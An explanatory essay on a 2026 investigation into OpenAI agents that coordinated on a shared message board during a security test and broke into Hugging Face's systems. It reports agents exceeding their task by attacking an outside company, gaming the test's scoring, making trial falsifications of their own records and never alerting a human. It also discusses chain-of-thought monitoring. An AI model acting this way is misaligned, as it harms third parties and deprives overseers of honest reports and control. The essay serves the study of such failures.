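In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit known security flaws. It later let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work, including their chains of thought. Two of the researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed public account of how a group of current AI systems reasoned its way to a harmful plan.

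Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to get hidden data called a flag. The designers of the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the assigned flaw doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some agents with impossible tasks found a shared system where they could leave messages. About 1,200 agents used it over the following days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

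Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. This would have been enough to pass, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained each flag. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to learn how to fool this second check, which OpenAI wasn't using.

The researchers used an AI model to classify the reasons in the chains of thought of 100 agents, all of which joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

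| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

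Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

### Human words and missing restraint

Much of the agents' recorded reasoning is recognisably human. They wrote with excitement about finding one another. They set up mailboxes, assigned jobs, allowed one another to veto risky steps, and began to sign messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. They also made familiar mistakes, such as announcing a pattern in the timing of some system crashes on very little evidence, then having to abandon it when the next crash didn't fit.

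The agents also pressured one another. Some experiments would reveal useful information but ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off, and another urged it to keep its word. The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and consistency were reasons to do it, and it apparently went ahead.

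The resemblance may be weaker than the published excerpts suggest. OpenAI allowed the researchers to print only 30 passages of original reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. A paraphrase in good English sounds more human than clipped notes do, and the researchers found many of the originals hard to interpret without much context. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, and noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

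Agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it might be unethical. One justified carrying on by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small trial falsifications, but the agents seemed not to care whether anyone read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents had never learned that a scorer might read them. DeepSeek, by contrast, graded R1's whole responses for harmlessness, including the reasoning. Grading the reasoning discourages harmful thoughts, but it could also teach a model not to write them down.

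The frankness is a problem for Dewey's hope that a system trained on human reasoning would avoid plans that people wouldn't endorse. These agents had learned that attacking an outside company was wrong, and many of them said so in writing before they attacked, but they didn't stop.

Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely made much difference to what an agent did, but the safeguard did sometimes work. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to interfere with the company's running machines. A third asked the group about emailing a researcher for access to a dataset. A fourth objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the email was never sent.

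None of the agents alerted a human, and the search found only between three and six that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the attack, there would have been about 12 reports, and the chance of none would have been around six in a million. The agents weren't independent, and some wrote that they had no way to contact anybody, although they didn't look for one. Still, it is hard to imagine 1,200 human security testers watching a break-in at another company for days without any of them telling the client.

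The agents' similarity probably made this worse. As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. People in a human crowd have different consciences, and a few may be stubborn enough to stop the rest. Nearly all of these agents came from one model, so whatever let one set its doubts aside was likely present in the others too.

### Whether copying or departing from people was to blame

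The agents' goal seems to have come from the rewards in their training. A human tester given an impossible task would normally say so, because her client wants to know about security, not her score. An agent trained with rewards for passing has a reason to look for another way to pass, and Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks led the agents to search widely for ways to cheat. The agents pursued a recorded pass rather than skill, much as the hospital's maximiser pursued a recorded rate.

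The reasoning that led to the attack was more like human reasoning. The agents went along on the grounds that others were already taking part, that the group needed help, and that promises should be kept. People have used all of these arguments to talk one another into things they would have refused to do alone. An imitator that learned from human groups would learn these arguments, along with the loyalty that makes them effective, so copying human reasoning more exactly wouldn't remove them.

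On balance, the case is stronger evidence against departing from human reasoning than against copying it. The agents still used human terms for right and wrong, but when doing right conflicted with getting a better score, they gave it much less weight than most people would. This conclusion rests partly on a guess about the agents' training, which the investigation didn't cover. One researcher offered another explanation, that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, so they may have treated the requests on the message board as instructions.

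Researchers could help settle the question by giving the same impossible tasks to copies of the model saved at different points in its training, and counting how often each copy cheats and how often it reports the problem. If cheating rose steadily during outcome training, the rewards would be the likely cause. If the earliest copies that could do the work already cheated as often as later ones, the cause would more likely be what they had learned from people. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run tests on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and closed it even to its own researchers.
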